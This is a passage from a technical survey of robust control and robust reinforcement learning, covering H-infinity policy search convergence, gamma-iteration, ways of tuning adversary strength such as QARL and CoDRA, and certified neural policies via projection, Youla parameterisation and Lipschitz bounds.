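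At a corner, the Clarke subdifferential replaces the gradient. It contains the limits of gradients at nearby points and all their weighted averages. A gain is Clarke stationary if this set contains zero, as it does at K = −6, where the set is the interval from −0.39 to 0.18. The Goldstein subdifferential also includes the gradients at every point within a distance δ. At K = −5.9 with δ = 0.2, it contains slopes of both signs and therefore zero, so the learner can detect that a minimum may be nearby.

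*Global Convergence of Direct Policy Search for State-Feedback H∞ Robust Control* (Guo and Hu, 2022) proves that Goldstein's subgradient method finds the global minimum. In each round, the method takes the shortest element F of the Goldstein subdifferential of radius δ and moves the gain K a distance δ in the direction opposite to F, which lowers the H∞ norm by at least δ‖F‖. In round n, counting from 0, δ is 0.99Δ₀/(n + 1), where Δ₀ is the distance between the edge of the stabilising set and the set of gains that are no worse than the starting gain. Every step is therefore too short to leave the stabilising set.

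At the starting gain K = −4.6, Δ₀ is 0.82. The first two steps move the gain to −5.41 and then −5.82. In the next two rounds the Goldstein set contains zero, so the radius shrinks and the gain does not change. The following step moves the gain to −5.98. The starting gain only has to be stabilising, so the method can start from −4.6, which left the adversary without a best response in alternating training.

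The proof must also rule out poor local minima. A change of variables makes the problem convex, so the bound on the norm falls steadily along a straight line from any gain's certificate to the optimum. In the original variables, this line corresponds to a curve of gains along which the norm starts falling immediately. Every gain that is not optimal therefore has a descent direction, so every Clarke stationary gain is globally optimal.

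### How many evaluations are enough

Guo and Hu proved that the norm approaches its minimum, but they did not bound how fast. The first bounds were on the number of steps needed to reach an approximately stationary gain. Watanabe, Liao and Zheng (2025), for example, proved that a plain subgradient method needs on the order of ε⁻⁴ steps. Such a bound does not determine how far the norm is from its minimum.

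Wang and Tang (2026), in *Zeroth-Order Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization with Convex Liftings*, supply this missing bound. For a plant with n_x states and n_u inputs, their method brings the norm within ε of its minimum with high probability, using on the order of

n_u n_x / ε³

evaluations of the norm, apart from logarithmic factors. The method never computes a subgradient. In each outer round it approximately minimises J(K) + m‖K − Kₙ‖², where Kₙ is the current gain. If m is large enough, the added term outweighs the negative curvature of J, so the problem becomes strongly convex on convex regions around Kₙ. The inner loop estimates slopes by comparing the norm at K + νz and K − νz for a random direction z and a small distance ν. Its first steps are deliberately short, so that with high probability no trial gain leaves the stabilising set.

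The exponent 3 comes from summing the inner steps over all outer rounds. After N outer rounds the remaining gap is of order 1/N, so reaching a gap of ε takes about 1/ε rounds. Round n needs a number of inner steps proportional to n², so the total over N rounds is proportional to N³, which is of order 1/ε³.

With four states, one input and ε = 0.01, the formula gives four million evaluations, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Wang and Tang also assume that each evaluation returns the exact norm and that the disturbance reaches every direction of the state. They leave noisy evaluations to future work. On a real plant, each evaluation would be an experiment with many measurements, so the bound does not count individual measurements.

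### Controllers that see only measurements

When the sensors do not measure the full state, the controller needs an internal state. *Output feedback Q-learning for discrete-time linear zero-sum games* (Rizvi and Lin, 2018) extends the value-based approach to this case. The internal state complicates policy search, because changing its coordinates changes the controller's matrices but not its behaviour. Every controller therefore belongs to a continuous family of equivalent controllers with the same H-infinity norm.

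Tang and Zheng showed in 2023 that a Clarke stationary controller is globally optimal if it has a nondegenerate certificate, one whose block linking the plant's state to the controller's state is invertible. Soleymani and Jaillet (2026), in *Algorithmic Optimality Guarantees for Nonsmooth H∞ Output-Feedback Policy Search*, remove the redundancy by choosing coordinates for the controller's state in which this block is the identity. They then prove that, within a bounded region of such controllers, a controller's gap to the best one in the region is at most a constant times the size of its smallest subgradient, so a nearly stationary controller is nearly optimal within that region.

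They acknowledge that this bound does not show that any particular algorithm stays in the region. Their convergence rate also includes a term for how much the subgradients change within a distance δ of the final controller. In the one-number system, the slope just beside the corner at −6 is about 0.18, but the Goldstein set contains zero for any δ that reaches across the corner. The extra term must therefore be at least 0.18, however small δ is, so the convergence rate is not very informative unless the algorithm lands exactly on the corner or δ is smaller than the remaining distance to it.

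Soleymani and Jaillet describe a method for known models that takes much less computation. A convex feasibility test determines whether a controller can achieve a given norm level, and bisection narrows down the best level. If the optimum is below 1, ten tests are enough to find a controller within 0.01 of it. Each test is a semidefinite program and takes more computation than one norm evaluation, but needing ten tests instead of millions of evaluations shows how valuable a model is.

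### μ synthesis by adversarial training

μ synthesis looks for the controller that tolerates the largest errors of a known structure. The standard method, DK-iteration, alternates between two problems. With the channel scaling fixed, it finds the best H-infinity controller for the scaled plant, and with the controller fixed, it finds the scaling that gives the lowest norm. (The D in the name stands for the scaling matrix, not for the disturbance matrix used here.)

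Keivan and colleagues carry out both steps with a simulator and no model. For the controller step, they first estimate the norm of the current loop. They then use double-loop adversarial training to solve the game at about that level. Its solution lies well inside the set of gains that meet the level, so it has a lower norm, and the procedure repeats from there. In the one-number system without scaling, exact calculations starting from the LQR gain give:

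| Gain K | Norm, used as the next level γ |
|---|---|
| −5.20 | 1.24 |
| −5.61 | 1.04 |
| −5.80 | 0.97 |
| −6 (the limit) | 0.912 |

Each game has a smooth objective, so the search approaches the corner without computing subgradients there. In the scaling step, the algorithm changes the scaling slightly, estimates the norm again and moves in the direction that lowers the norm.

The simulator needs two channels that an ordinary one lacks, an input at the point where the modelling error would enter and an output for the signal that would drive the error. Keivan and colleagues explain that a designer can add these channels to a nominal simulator for errors at the plant's input.

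The learner estimates the norm by power iteration. It feeds a signal into the loop, reverses the output in time and feeds it back in, and repeated rounds pick out the input that the loop amplifies most. Because each run has a finite length, the estimate is typically too low, and the error is worst for loops close to instability. For a closed-loop factor of 0.99, the true gain from w to x is 100, but a 100-step experiment cannot measure a gain above about 45. Double-loop training must start from a controller that meets the game's level, so an underestimate also leaves the next game without a valid starting point.

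Even with perfect estimates, alternating between optimizing the controller and the scaling does not always reach the best pair. For state feedback with a constant scaling, a designer who has a model can avoid this by solving a convex problem for both at once. Keivan and colleagues give only numerical evidence for the full model-free algorithm.

### How the controller changes with the task

These methods each learn a controller for one task. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that sees the right controllers for some tasks and must infer them for others. In the paper's theory, the task is the state-cost matrix Q, and safety means H-infinity robustness. The paper compares the Lipschitz constants of two mappings, one from Q to the LQR gain and one from Q to the H-infinity gain. The Lipschitz constant is the largest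 change in the gain per unit of change in Q, and a mapping with a larger constant is generally harder to learn from examples.

They first prove an upper bound for LQR,

Lip(LQR) ≤ 2‖A‖‖B‖‖R⁻¹‖(1 + 2‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖).

They then prove that the constant for H-infinity control is at least

α³ / [‖A‖(2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)]

times the constant for LQR, where α is at most 1 and measures how far the extreme values of A, B and R occur in the same direction. This factor can be arbitrarily large, but it can also be below 1, in which case the theorem does not establish which controller varies faster.

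The theorem's assumptions are strict. A, B and D must be symmetric and commute with each other and with R, and the plant must be very stable without control. With one state and B = R = 1, A must be below 0.26 in magnitude, and the factor exceeds 1 only when A is below 0.17.

In this one-state case, elementary calculus shows that for A between 0 and 1, the H-infinity gain equals Q/(1 − A) until it reaches A, and then stays at A. For A = 0.1, its steepest slope is 1.11, compared with 0.10 for LQR. The ratio of 11 is far above the 1.67 that the theorem guarantees. However, the H-infinity gain changes only for Q below 0.09. Over the remaining 91 per cent of the task range it is constant and so trivial to learn, which a Lipschitz constant does not reflect.

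The theorem excludes unstable plants with one state, and for these the order reverses. Their H-infinity gain is A/B for every positive Q. In the one-number system this gain is −6, while the LQR gain moves from −5.18 to −5.20 as Q rises from near 0 to 1.

The experiments support the general claim in more cases than the theorem covers. On random stable plants with four states, the estimated Lipschitz constant was consistently larger for H-infinity control, even when the theorem's assumptions failed. With ten states and a learner that matched its training examples exactly, the average error on new tasks was 1,266 for H-infinity gains and 14 for LQR gains.

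Slutzky and colleagues also trained a network to fly a simulated quadcopter to different targets by imitating a teacher. One teacher had learned to withstand adversarial forces, and another ignored disturbances. On training targets, the error was small with both teachers, at 0.71 for the robust one and 0.33 for the other, but on new targets it rose to 194 and 25, respectively. In a third experiment, a language model learned office tasks from a teacher, and its error on new tasks was 25.9 when the teacher had safety instructions and 16.9 when it did not. All these errors measure distance from the teacher's actions, not how often the learner behaved unsafely.

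## Choosing how strong the adversary is

Every worst-case method has a number that sets the adversary's strength. In H-infinity control it is the attenuation level γ, and a smaller γ penalizes the adversary less. In RARL it is the adversary's maximum force, and in a robust Markov decision process it is the size of the uncertainty set. A very weak adversary leaves the controller about as fragile as ordinary training or LQR would, while a very strong one can make the task impossible.

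### Lowering γ until a test fails

Control engineers find the smallest feasible γ by bisection, a procedure they call γ-iteration. It works because a controller that achieves one level also achieves every higher level. The documentation for MathWorks' *hinfsyn*, a function that designs H-infinity controllers from measurements, sets out the steps:

1. Choose a low and a high estimate of the critical level γ*.
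2. Pick a γ between them and solve the two Riccati equations, with scaled solutions X and Y.
3. Pass this γ if both solutions exist, neither has a negative eigenvalue, and ρ(XY) < 1.
4. If γ passes, make it the new high estimate. If it fails, make it the new low one.
5. Stop when the last level that passed and the last that failed differ by less than 1 per cent, and return the controller for the smallest level that passed.

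The condition on ρ(XY) is a scaled form of Bernhard's condition, ρ(ΣP) < γ². *High Performance Computing of SDRE models with Discrete Kalman Filtering* (2026) derives a rule for adjusting γ until the condition holds, using the fact that ρ(ΣP) never increases as γ rises.

When the controller sees the full state, there is only one Riccati equation, and the test is whether S = γ² − DᵀPD is positive. For the scalar system, the search starts from estimates of 0 and 1.44 and takes eight tests.

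| γ tested | S | Result | P̃ | Gain K* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.720 | −0.397 | fails | | |
| 1.080 | 0.368 | passes | 112 | −5.75 |
| 0.900 | −0.026 | fails | | |
| 0.990 | 0.166 | passes | 214 | −5.86 |
| 0.945 | 0.069 | passes | 475 | −5.94 |
| 0.923 | 0.021 | passes | 1,480 | −5.98 |
| 0.911 | −0.002 | fails | | |
| 0.917 | 0.009 | passes | 3,317 | −5.99 |

The result, 0.917, is within 1 per cent of the exact threshold of 0.912.

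### Stopping short of the limit

Designers rarely use the controller from the last passing test. One reason is that computing P̃ involves dividing by S, which approaches zero at the threshold. At γ = 0.917, a 1.2 per cent error in DᵀPD is enough to make S negative, so small rounding or modelling errors can determine whether the design exists. At γ = 1.44, the same error changes S by less than 1 per cent.

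The risk of large gains is another reason to choose a suboptimal controller. In this plant K* stays near −6, but a controller that works from measurements contains the inverse of I − ΣP/γ², which can grow without bound as ρ(ΣP) approaches γ². MathWorks warns that gains can become large near the optimum, and the manual for Octave's *hinfsyn* recommends suboptimal controllers "for stability reasons".

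Designing for a level above the lowest achievable norm often loses little robustness, because the controller's actual norm is usually below the design level. In MathWorks' example of a car suspension with nine states, the lowest achievable norm is 0.9405. A search restricted to levels between 1.4 and 1.6 ends at 1.41, but the resulting controller has an actual norm of 0.946. In the one-number system, designing for 1.08 instead of 0.917 raises the actual norm from 0.917 to 0.987 and lowers the undisturbed cost from 36.9 to 34.5.

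The small gain theorem converts the size of the expected modelling error into a limit on the H∞ norm, so the designer can work out how far above its smallest feasible value the norm can be. Among the controllers that meet this limit, mixed design chooses the one with the best average performance. *Optimal Infinite-Horizon Mixed H2/H∞ Control* (2024) does this for limits between the smallest feasible value and a second, higher value.

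Low values of γ also make some designs harder to compute. *State-space solution to a minimum-entropy H∞-optimal control problem* (2014) iteratively solves a problem with restricted information and runs its tests at about twice the optimal γ. The usual starting point sometimes fails when γ is close to the optimum. In preliminary simulations, lowering γ gradually and starting each search from the previous solution worked very well. Adversarial learning later adopted a similar strategy.

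### A force limit set by hand

The stated aim of Pinto and colleagues was to maximise the conditional value at risk, the average return over the worst fraction of possible models. Finding those models by sampling is difficult, so they trained an adversary to find bad trajectories and used its maximum force in place of the fraction. A stronger adversary corresponds to a smaller, worse fraction, and zero force gives ordinary reinforcement learning. They did not derive a formula for converting force into a fraction, and they warned that very large forces bias the sampled data and make learning unstable.

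The one-number system shows how a task becomes impossible. Suppose the protagonist's input cannot exceed 1 in size. Without an adversary, the protagonist can bring the state back from any distance below 0.265. Further out, the state grows faster than the largest input can reduce it. An adversary with the same limit of 1 reduces this distance to 0.176. If the adversary's limit exceeds 1.11, no starting state is safe, because one push from zero takes the state beyond recovery. Every policy then fails eventually, and the learner can infer little from the returns about which policy is better.

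Nobody can do this calculation by hand for a walking robot, and RARL has no equivalent of the Riccati test. A failed training run might mean that the task is impossible or that the learner did not find a good policy. Researchers therefore tune the limit by trial and error. Tessler and colleagues' trouble with the inverted pendulum suggests that a value that suits one task may not suit another.

### Making the adversary more rational over time

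In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023) keep the force limit fixed and vary how well the adversary chooses its pushes. The adversary picks each push with a probability proportional to exp(−J/τ), where J is the protagonist's return after that push and τ is a temperature. If the adversary has to choose between a push that leaves the protagonist a return of 8 and one that leaves it 10, it picks the more harmful push with probability 0.55 at τ = 10, 0.88 at τ = 1, and almost always at τ = 0.1. When both players choose this way, game theorists call the outcome a quantal response equilibrium, and it becomes a Nash equilibrium as both temperatures fall to zero.

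The QARL algorithm starts with a nearly random adversary. In each round it draws several temperatures from a probability distribution and trains both players at those temperatures. It then shifts the distribution towards zero, while keeping the protagonist's expected return above a threshold and limiting how much the distribution changes in one round. The designer still has to choose the threshold, but a return is easier to interpret than a force. On one hopping task the threshold was 5, because a lower return meant the policy was failing badly.

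Reddi and colleagues tested QARL on 15 MuJoCo tasks with deliberately strong forces. They froze each protagonist, trained a fresh adversary against it and measured the return. They also measured the return without an adversary under altered conditions, such as different masses and frictions. The table gives the average change relative to SAC trained without an adversary.

| Method | Against a fresh adversary | With altered conditions |
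|---|---|---|
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| MixedNE-LD (RARL with noisy gradient steps) | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| CAT (force raised on a fixed schedule) | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Force Curriculum (force raised by QARL's rule) | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

RARL did worse against an adversary than a learner trained without one, which is strong evidence that too much force harms training. Force Curriculum used the same kind of automatic schedule as QARL but was the method least robust to altered conditions. This may be because a random adversary with a high force limit exposes the protagonist to large pushes from the start, whereas a low limit prevents them until late in training.

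In a separate maze task, a four-legged robot had to cross an area where the adversary controlled the wind. The QARL policy learned to anchor one leg and move with the others, and it withstood winds four times as strong as those in training. RARL converged to a policy that did not solve the task. Force Curriculum sometimes succeeded in the strongest wind, so the advantage of changing rationality instead of force is smaller there.

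### Cost per unit of disturbance

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, regulate the adversary by changing its objective. Their method, CoDRA, uses the ratio J₁/J₂, where J₁ is the discounted cost and J₂ is the discounted energy of the disturbance. The protagonist lowers the ratio and the adversary raises it. Taking the logarithm gives the adversary's update direction,

∇J₁/J₁ − ∇J₂/J₂.

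A larger push therefore helps the adversary only if it raises the cost J₁ by a greater percentage than the disturbance energy J₂. Multiplying the adversary's update direction by J₁ gives ∇J₁ − (J₁/J₂)∇J₂, which is its gradient in the soft-constrained game with γ² equal to the current ratio J₁/J₂. The method therefore resets the penalty on disturbances throughout training. The protagonist's update direction is the same as in RARL, and only the step size differs.

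The ratio resembles the squared H-infinity norm, but Lee and Lee state that it gives no formal H-infinity guarantee, because they evaluate it for one learned adversary and not for the worst disturbance. The ratio is also flawed when the system does not start at rest, because the cost incurred without any disturbance stays in the numerator. An adversary can then make the ratio arbitrarily large by applying almost no disturbance. In the experiments, the pendulums started almost upright, and the algorithm added 1 to the size of each denominator, which prevents a very small disturbance from inflating the ratio without limit. The added 1 acts partly as a trade-off parameter, since measuring the cost in different units would change the adversary's behaviour, although Lee and Lee present the method as having no such parameter.

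Each method was trained with 20 random seeds on two pendulum tasks. The adversary still had a maximum force, which was 5 on the double pendulum. The test replaced the adversary with a constant push. On the double pendulum, CoDRA had the lowest average cost at every force tested.

| Constant force | CoDRA | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.91 (random pushes) |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 (random pushes) |
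| 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 (RARL) |
| 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 (RARL) |

At a force of 4, CoDRA fell in 8 per cent of episodes and the main baselines fell in 54 to 100 per cent. Random pushes, a baseline that Pinto and colleagues did not include, beat RARL at low forces, so part of the benefit of adversarial training may come simply from exposure to disturbances.

The other results are weaker. When the masses of the links changed, CoDRA's average cost did not differ statistically from that of training with random pushes. With a light lower link and a heavy upper one, its cost was 6.17, against 1.65 for Tessler and colleagues' probabilistic method. On the single pendulum, its cost without disturbances was 1.91, about three times that of ordinary training, and it did worse than RARL under the largest force. Lee and Lee suggest that the method helps most where an unregulated adversary would cause falls.

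### Attacks that leave part of the reward

A single adversary strength for the whole task can be too high in one place and too low in another. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi et al., 2026) gives the example of a narrow bridge. In open terrain an agent can recover from large errors, but on the bridge the same errors make it fall. If the agent has to cross the bridge, it learns nothing from training with those errors.

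They therefore limit the damage an attack can do. Let Q₀ be the best achievable value without an attack, and Q₁ the best achievable value under the strongest attack. An attack is acceptable at a given state and action if a policy adapted to it can still achieve

Q₁ + α(Q₀ − Q₁).

With Q₀ = 10, Q₁ = 2 and α = 0.6, the attack must leave a value of at least 6.8. If we ignore a correction term, the protagonist should take a safer route when the gain in the worst case exceeds α/(1 − α) times the loss in the normal case. For α = 0.6 this factor is 1.5, so a route with values of 9 in the normal case and 4 in the worst case is better than one with values of 10 and 2.

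The maximum attack size still matters because if the strongest attack destroys all reward everywhere, every route has the same worst case and the protagonist has no reason to prefer a safer one. Schott and colleagues tried several sizes before choosing 0.3 for the set that defines α, and they occasionally used attacks of up to 0.5 in training.

Computing Q₀ and Q₁ exactly would require the optimal policies. For neural networks, Schott and colleagues use a slowly updated copy of the protagonist and train a critic to predict its return for each attack size. At every step the algorithm checks 40 sizes, finds the largest acceptable one and draws a random size that rarely exceeds it. The gradient of a critic determines the attack's direction.

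They tested the method on HalfCheetah with false observations, starting from a trained SAC policy and continuing for 30 million steps. Training with one fixed attack size made the policy robust mainly to that size, while training with random sizes gave broader protection. The new method with α = 0.6 achieved higher reward than either under every attack tested. It also achieved higher reward than training with random sizes when there was no attack. The results come from three seeds on one task, and the experiments do not cover errors in the dynamics.

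### Penalising departures from expected behaviour

When the disturbance comes from other decision-makers, such as drivers or competing firms, the designer often has some idea of what they will do. Velasevic, Lanzetti and Mazumdar (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Control*, use this information to define the adversary. Each player imagines an adversary that replaces the other players' actions v with its own choice d and pays

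s|d|² + m|d − v|².

The first term is the energy penalty of H-infinity control. The second penalises departures from the policies that the others are expected to follow. Completing the square gives

(s + m)|d − mv/(s + m)|² + sm|v|²/(s + m),

so the adversary pays least for its own choice when d is a fraction m/(s + m) of the expected action. If s = m, this is halfway between doing nothing and doing what the player expects.

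As m falls to zero, the expected policies no longer have any effect, and each player solves an H-infinity problem, provided that s is above the critical level. If s is zero and m grows without limit, the adversary has to copy the other players, so each player plays a best response to them and the result is a Nash equilibrium. Intermediate values of m give what Velasevic and colleagues call strategically robust equilibria.

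Their first example has two players who control x(t+1) = 1.05x(t) + u₁(t) + u₂(t), and whose costs depend on their own inputs and the final state. In the Nash equilibrium each relies on the other, and for most of the game the state is multiplied by 0.98 at each step. Because this factor is so close to 1, small changes in either player's policy can greatly affect the cost. When player 1 protects itself with m = 1.2 and player 2 does not, the factor falls to 0.464.

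A small m also makes an equilibrium easier to compute, because each player's design depends only weakly on the others. For games without a time limit, Velasevic and colleagues prove that repeated best responses converge when m is small enough and each separate H-infinity problem has a solution. Each best response is an H-infinity design, unlike in alternating training, where replying to a single frozen disturbance caused trouble.

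### The price of caution

Many engineers object that worst-case design is too conservative because it gives up everyday performance to guard against disturbances that may never occur. Velasevic and colleagues make this objection to treating other agents as arbitrary disturbances, since those agents have aims of their own. Schott and colleagues illustrate it with a grid world where the agent must take a path past dangerous cells to reach a goal. Under standard robust planning with a large uncertainty set, the agent avoids the path and never reaches the goal, but with α = 0.3 it takes the path.

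A designer can choose the adversary's strength by measuring how much performance is lost in exchange for robustness and deciding whether that loss is acceptable. The costs and norms of the five gains show this tradeoff for the one-number system. Velasevic and colleagues measure it for a network in which four outer nodes surround a central one.

| Central node's controller | Cost with expected behaviour | Cost with two hostile neighbours |
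|---|---|---|
| Not robust | 2.45 | 19.70 |
| Robust, m = 0.05 | 4.51 | 9.18 |

The robust controller's cost is 84 per cent higher than the non-robust controller's in normal operation, but less than half as high under attack. If normal operation and this attack were the only two possibilities, the robust controller would have the lower expected cost whenever the chance of an attack exceeded 16 per cent. The test is somewhat biased towards the robust controller, because the hostile neighbours follow the same policy that its design assumed.

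A test with random errors gives a less one-sided comparison. Velasevic and colleagues ran a three-step, two-player game 100,000 times, adding a random constant to player 2's input. Making player 1 robust lowered its median cost from 5.18 to 4.40 and its 95th percentile from 43.7 to 33.0. The 5th percentile rose from 0.07 to 0.65, so robustness raised player 1's cost mainly in games where it would have been low anyway.

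More caution does not always reduce performance. In a simulated line of vehicles that started too close together, stronger robustness made the followers leave larger gaps. When they started at the desired distance, the level of robustness made no difference. In a market game where firms choose how much to produce, each firm's profit rose from 46.3 to 53.0 as m fell from 5 to 2, then dropped to 48.5 at m = 1. The firms earned more because they all cut production, which raised the price. A protagonist facing only wind or friction cannot gain this way, because neither adjusts its behavior when the protagonist becomes more cautious.

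## Building stability and gain limits into learned policies

Training against a well-chosen adversary makes a robust policy more likely, but it does not limit the damage an unfamiliar disturbance can do. Several groups have tried to combine deep reinforcement learning with certificates, which do limit that damage. Some of their methods guarantee stability for every disturbance in a stated class, while others only penalise the learner when a robustness condition fails on recorded data.

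### Storage functions

Most of these methods start from a storage function, a function V of the state that is never negative. A closed loop with disturbance w and output z satisfies the dissipation inequality at level γ if, at every state and for every disturbance,

V(x(t+1)) − V(x(t)) ≤ γ²|w(t)|² − |z(t)|².

The bounded real lemma is the linear case, with V = xᵀPx. As there, summing over time cancels the intermediate values of V, and because V is never negative,

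Σ|z(t)|² ≤ γ² Σ|w(t)|² + V(x(0)).

When V starts at 0, this is the energy-gain bound of H-infinity control. The summation does not require linearity, so both V and the policy can be neural networks. V can also prove stability. Without a disturbance, V decreases at every step where the output is nonzero, so V is a Lyapunov function if it is positive away from the target and the output is zero only at the target.

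The difficult part is making the inequality hold at every state.

### Projecting an action onto a safe set

Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020), in *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees within Neural Network Policies*, let a network propose an action and correct it whenever it would break a Lyapunov condition. Their main example is a continuous-time plant,

dx/dt = Ax + Bu + Dw, with |w| ≤ |Cx + Gu|,

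where all five matrices are known. Within its limit, w may be any function of the state, the input and time. The limit grows with the state and the command, as the force from a modelling error does.

The method has five steps:

1. Before training, solve a linear matrix inequality for a gain K and a matrix P. Under the linear law u = −Kx, the function V = xᵀPx then decays at a rate of at least α, meaning dV/dt ≤ −αV, for every permitted w. Among the solutions, choose the one that minimises an LQR cost.
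2. At the current state, find all the actions that keep this rate of decay. The worst disturbance points in the direction of DᵀPx, so the condition on u is 2xᵀP(Ax + Bu) + 2|DᵀPx| |Cx + Gu| ≤ −α xᵀPx.
3. Let the network propose an action û.
4. If û meets the condition, apply it. If not, apply the nearest action that does.
5. During training, differentiate through the correction, so that the network learns from the action that the plant actually received.

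The set in step 2 always contains −Kx, so it is never empty. It is also convex, so the nearest action is unique. When G = 0, the condition has the form aᵀu ≤ b, with a = 2BᵀPx, and the correction subtracts (aᵀû − b)a/|a|² from the proposal û. When G ≠ 0, an iterative solver finds the nearest action.

For the plant dx/dt = x + u + w with |w| ≤ 0.5|x| and α = 1, the condition reduces to u ≤ −2 at x = 1. A proposed u of −1.2 becomes −2, while a proposed u of −3 stays the same.

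The guarantee rests on these assumptions:

- The matrices are correct and w never exceeds its limit.
- The controller measures the full state.
- The linear matrix inequality has a solution, so a linear controller with a quadratic Lyapunov function can already stabilise the plant. The network can improve on that controller's performance, but it cannot rescue a plant for which the linear design fails.
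- The actuators can deliver any action the projection selects.
- The controller corrects its action continuously.

The last assumption matters because, in the example, the set at x = 1 also contains u = −30. A computer that held this input for a tenth of a second would drive the state past zero to about −2.

The limit on w is also zero when the state and the input are zero, so this version does not cover a steady wind. Donti and colleagues derive a separate projection for H-infinity problems. For a cart-pole and a planar quadrotor, w is the error from linearising the dynamics, and its limit holds only near the equilibrium. They therefore start each episode inside a level set of V that lies within this region, and the state stays in that set because V only decreases.

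In simulation, they compared average quadratic losses under ordinary conditions and under disturbances optimised against each controller. The table gives the ordinary loss first. PPO is a policy gradient method that limits the size of each update. The last column shows PPO with the projection added.

| Plant | PPO | RARL | Robust linear controller | PPO with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, G = 0 | 21 / unstable | 27 / unstable | 253 / 1009 | 33 / 2321 |
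| Random, G ≠ 0 | 82 / unstable | 147 / unstable | 199 / 1900 | 80 / 1669 |
| Cart-pole | 7.2 / 172.1 | 8.3 / 41.2 | 10.2 / 42.2 | 8.4 / 16.3 |
| Quadrotor | 7.7 / 137.6 | 12.2 / 63.1 | 13.8 / 64.8 | 8.3 / 26.5 |
| Microgrid | 0.61 / unstable | 0.67 / 2.17 | 0.73 / 0.99 | 0.61 / 8.91 |

The projected policy never became unstable, even during training, and its ordinary loss was lower than the linear controller's on every plant. Under attack it did worse than the linear controller on two plants, and on the microgrid its loss was nine times as high. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that the state decays but does not limit control effort. RARL had no certificate and lost stability on both random plants, but on the cart-pole and the quadrotor it withstood attacks about as well as the linear controller.

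### Controllers that are stable for every parameter value

Projection corrects one action at a time. Another approach gives the controller a structure in which no choice of parameters can destabilise the plant, so ordinary gradient descent can search over them without constraints. The idea comes from the Youla parameterisation of the 1970s. *React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines it with neural networks.

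The design starts with a base controller that already stabilises the plant. An observer uses the model and the applied inputs to predict each measurement. A learned dynamic system, called Q, converts the prediction errors (measurement minus prediction) into an additional input.

If the model is exact and the controller measures the full state, the surprise is the effect of the last disturbance, Dw(t−1), regardless of what Q has done. Q's output therefore never feeds back into its own input, so Q cannot create an unstable loop. A stable Q turns a bounded disturbance into a bounded extra control input, and the stable base loop then keeps the state bounded.

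For linear plants, this structure can represent every stabilising linear controller with some stable Q. Nonlinear plants are harder to handle. *Parametrizations of All Stable Closed-loop Responses* (2024) notes that several early nonlinear versions contained the inverse of an operator, which complicates the optimisation. For Q, Barbara and colleagues use a recurrent equilibrium network, a neural network with memory that is stable for every setting of its parameters. Stability then does not depend on the reward, so they can train over short horizons and with rewards that do not encourage stability.

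Contraction is a stronger requirement than decay to one target. A system is contracting if two copies that start in different states but receive the same inputs approach each other exponentially. This suits a learned controller that has to work in conditions outside its training data. Barbara and colleagues show that a contracting Q with limited sensitivity to its input preserves contraction if the plant is nonlinear or if the sensors measure only part of the state. If both are true, unknown disturbances can destroy contraction, but the response to known inputs still contracts and the response to unknown disturbances stays bounded.

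Modelling errors bring back the feedback loop that the structure was meant to remove. In the one-number system with the base gain K = −6, suppose Q multiplies the latest surprise by a constant c. If the model is exact, any c keeps the system stable. If the true A is 3.2 instead of 2.7, the surprise also contains 0.5x, which depends on Q's earlier outputs. With c = 5, the state grows by about 6 per cent a step, although the base controller alone would halve it each step. The small gain theorem guarantees stability if Q's own gain is small enough.

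A suitable base controller may also be hard to find. *Characterizing all locally exponentially stabilizing controllers as a linear feedback plus learnable* (2026) notes that engineers often have only a controller designed for the linearised plant, and that controller works near one operating point. The paper therefore parameterises controllers that stabilise the plant locally.

### Limiting how sharply a policy reacts

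If neither a base controller nor a model is available, a designer can still limit the policy itself. A policy π has Lipschitz bound ℓ if

|π(x) − π(y)| ≤ ℓ|x − y| for all states x and y.

If a policy is Lipschitz with constant ℓ, a sensor error of size v changes the action by at most ℓv. For the linear policy u = −Kx, the smallest such ℓ is the largest singular value of K.

This proven limit applies only to the controller and does not guarantee that the closed loop is stable. A policy that always outputs zero has ℓ = 0 but leaves an unstable system unstable. In the one-number system, the control input must be more than 3.78 times the state to bring the state closer to zero. A policy that outputs zero at the target and has ℓ below 3.78 therefore cannot stabilise the system.

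The exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard to compute, so designers use upper bounds. The simplest bound is the product of the layers' largest singular values, but it can be far too high. Suppose one layer scales two channels by 2 and ½, and the next scales them by ½ and 2. Together they amplify neither channel, but the bound is 4. Spectral normalisation, a common method, limits each layer separately, so it excludes such combinations. The newer Sandwich layer allows one part of the network to amplify a signal that another part attenuates.

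*On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) compared an unconstrained policy with Lipschitz-bounded Sandwich policies on a pendulum swing-up task. Without disturbances, the unconstrained policy scored −153 and the Sandwich policy with a bound of ℓ = 4 scored −157, so the bound barely affected performance. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, or observations perturbed by up to 0.11, only the Sandwich policy kept the pendulum upright. Tightening the bound to ℓ = 3 reduced performance even without disturbances, probably because the best swing-up policy switches its torque abruptly.

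The choice of layer had a large effect on performance in the video game Pong. With ℓ at 20 or below, spectral normalisation and another conservative method never produced a winning policy. A Sandwich policy with ℓ = 10 won except under noise that would make the game difficult for a person.

### When the inequality holds only on samples

A learner that has only a simulator can train another network to represent V. It then records steps, measures how far they violate the dissipation inequality, and penalizes the violation in the protagonist's objective. The penalty's weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, usually rises while violations continue.

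Satisfying a constraint on sampled data does not prove that it holds for all states. In the earlier nonlinear example, the linear law u = −1.15x fails for states beyond 1.07. A learner that uses V = x² finds no violation if it has only visited states up to 1, without disturbances.

Averaging weakens the test further. If the recorded states follow the policy's long-run distribution, the average of V is the same at the next step as at the current one. The two terms cancel, leaving only the requirement that the average cost be below a multiple of the average disturbance. This is the gain bound itself, tested only on the disturbances that occurred. V can still help during training because, much like a critic, it rewards the protagonist for reaching states with lower future costs.

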